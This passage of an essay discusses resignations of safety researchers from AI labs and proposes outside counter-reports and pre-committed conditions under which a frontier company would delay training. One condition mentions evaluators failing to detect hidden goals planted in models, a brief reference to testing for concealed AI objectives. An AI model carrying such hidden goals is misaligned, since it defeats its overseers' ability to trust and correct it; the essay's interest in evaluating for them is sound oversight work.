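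Others have left, including Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic on 8 September after three years of pretraining research there and at OpenAI. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote in a series of posts that had 169 million views within days, according to *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026). *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science work, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet.

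Amodei responded, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him." Four days after the resignation, Amodei published his first essay on slowing down. Coxon may have influenced the essay, but Anthropic had said before he left that it would say more about pacing in the coming weeks.

In October, Digital Market Reports wrote that David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit, calling the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when needed.

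None of these replies tests whether the company needs to be at the frontier. Amodei can agree with Coxon about the danger and still think that Anthropic's absence would make it worse. Their main disagreement may be over whether a careful company does more good by taking part than harm by speeding up the field. Resignation is a poor way to settle this, because the person who leaves loses access to the evidence and the company loses a sincere dissenter. Anthropic clearly has authentic dissent, but nobody has to answer the dissenters in detail.

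### A test for one company

The board should commission the test, because the chief executive is usually the strategy's main author. The board could choose a claim such as "If we delayed all our new models by six months, a developer with weaker safeguards would take the lead." An outside team with access to the company's internal forecasts and records would then write a counter-report.

| Premise | What the team would need to see |
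|---|---|
| The company is more careful than whoever would replace it | Its unpublished safety tests, and comparable ones from a rival |
| Slowing down would cost it its place | Forecasts and sales figures from before and after earlier pauses |
| Rivals would not slow down too | How they responded to those pauses |
| It must lead to have influence | Which of its safety practices rivals copied, and whether it was ahead at the time |
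| Its care outweighs the speed it adds to the race | How soon rivals matched its advances, and whether they were copying it |

The first premise is hard to test from inside one company. Two companies could hire the same team to compare their safety tests without showing either company the other's tests. Amodei notes that some coordination between companies is legally difficult and will need government support, so lawyers would have to approve the arrangement first.

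The company should also write down in advance what would make it slow down. Amodei's promise to stop if safe AI proves impossible is hard to check unless the company says what evidence would convince it. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions to slow down".

| If this happens | The company will |
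|---|---|
| Its best model is more than four months ahead of every rival's on tests that no developer has seen | Delay its next training run by two months |
| Outside evaluators miss more than one in ten hidden goals planted in its models | Train nothing more capable until they do better |
| Two leading rivals accept a delay that evaluators can verify | Match it within 30 days |

The first condition follows from the company's own argument. If it wants a lead so that it has time to be careful, it should be willing to say how much of the lead it would use for that. CA23 predicts that Anthropic will have less than a month of lead available for this purpose. If that is right, the company would never meet the condition, and it would have to explain how else racing makes AI safer.

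Before its delay ends in January, Anthropic could forecast the chance that a rival will overtake it by the end of March, and the chance that another leading company will announce its own delay. If it gave a 70 per cent chance of being overtaken and then kept its place, that would be some evidence that it overestimates the competitive harm of slowing down. A single delay wouldn't settle the question, but several might, especially if OpenAI did the same.

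At the end, the company should publish the counter-report with its answer to each main objection. It may need to remove trade secrets and security details, but the reviewers should be free to say whether the missing material affects their conclusions. Otherwise the company would again be choosing what to include.

A company could still rewrite its conditions just before they applied. Promising to announce and explain any change a month ahead would at least make a retreat visible. The promise to match rivals' delays should be the easiest to keep, because a company would not have to delay unless its rivals did. Both OpenAI and Anthropic say they want the industry to slow down together. If each published such a promise and let outside evaluators verify it, they would soon find out whether competition had really been stopping them from slowing down.
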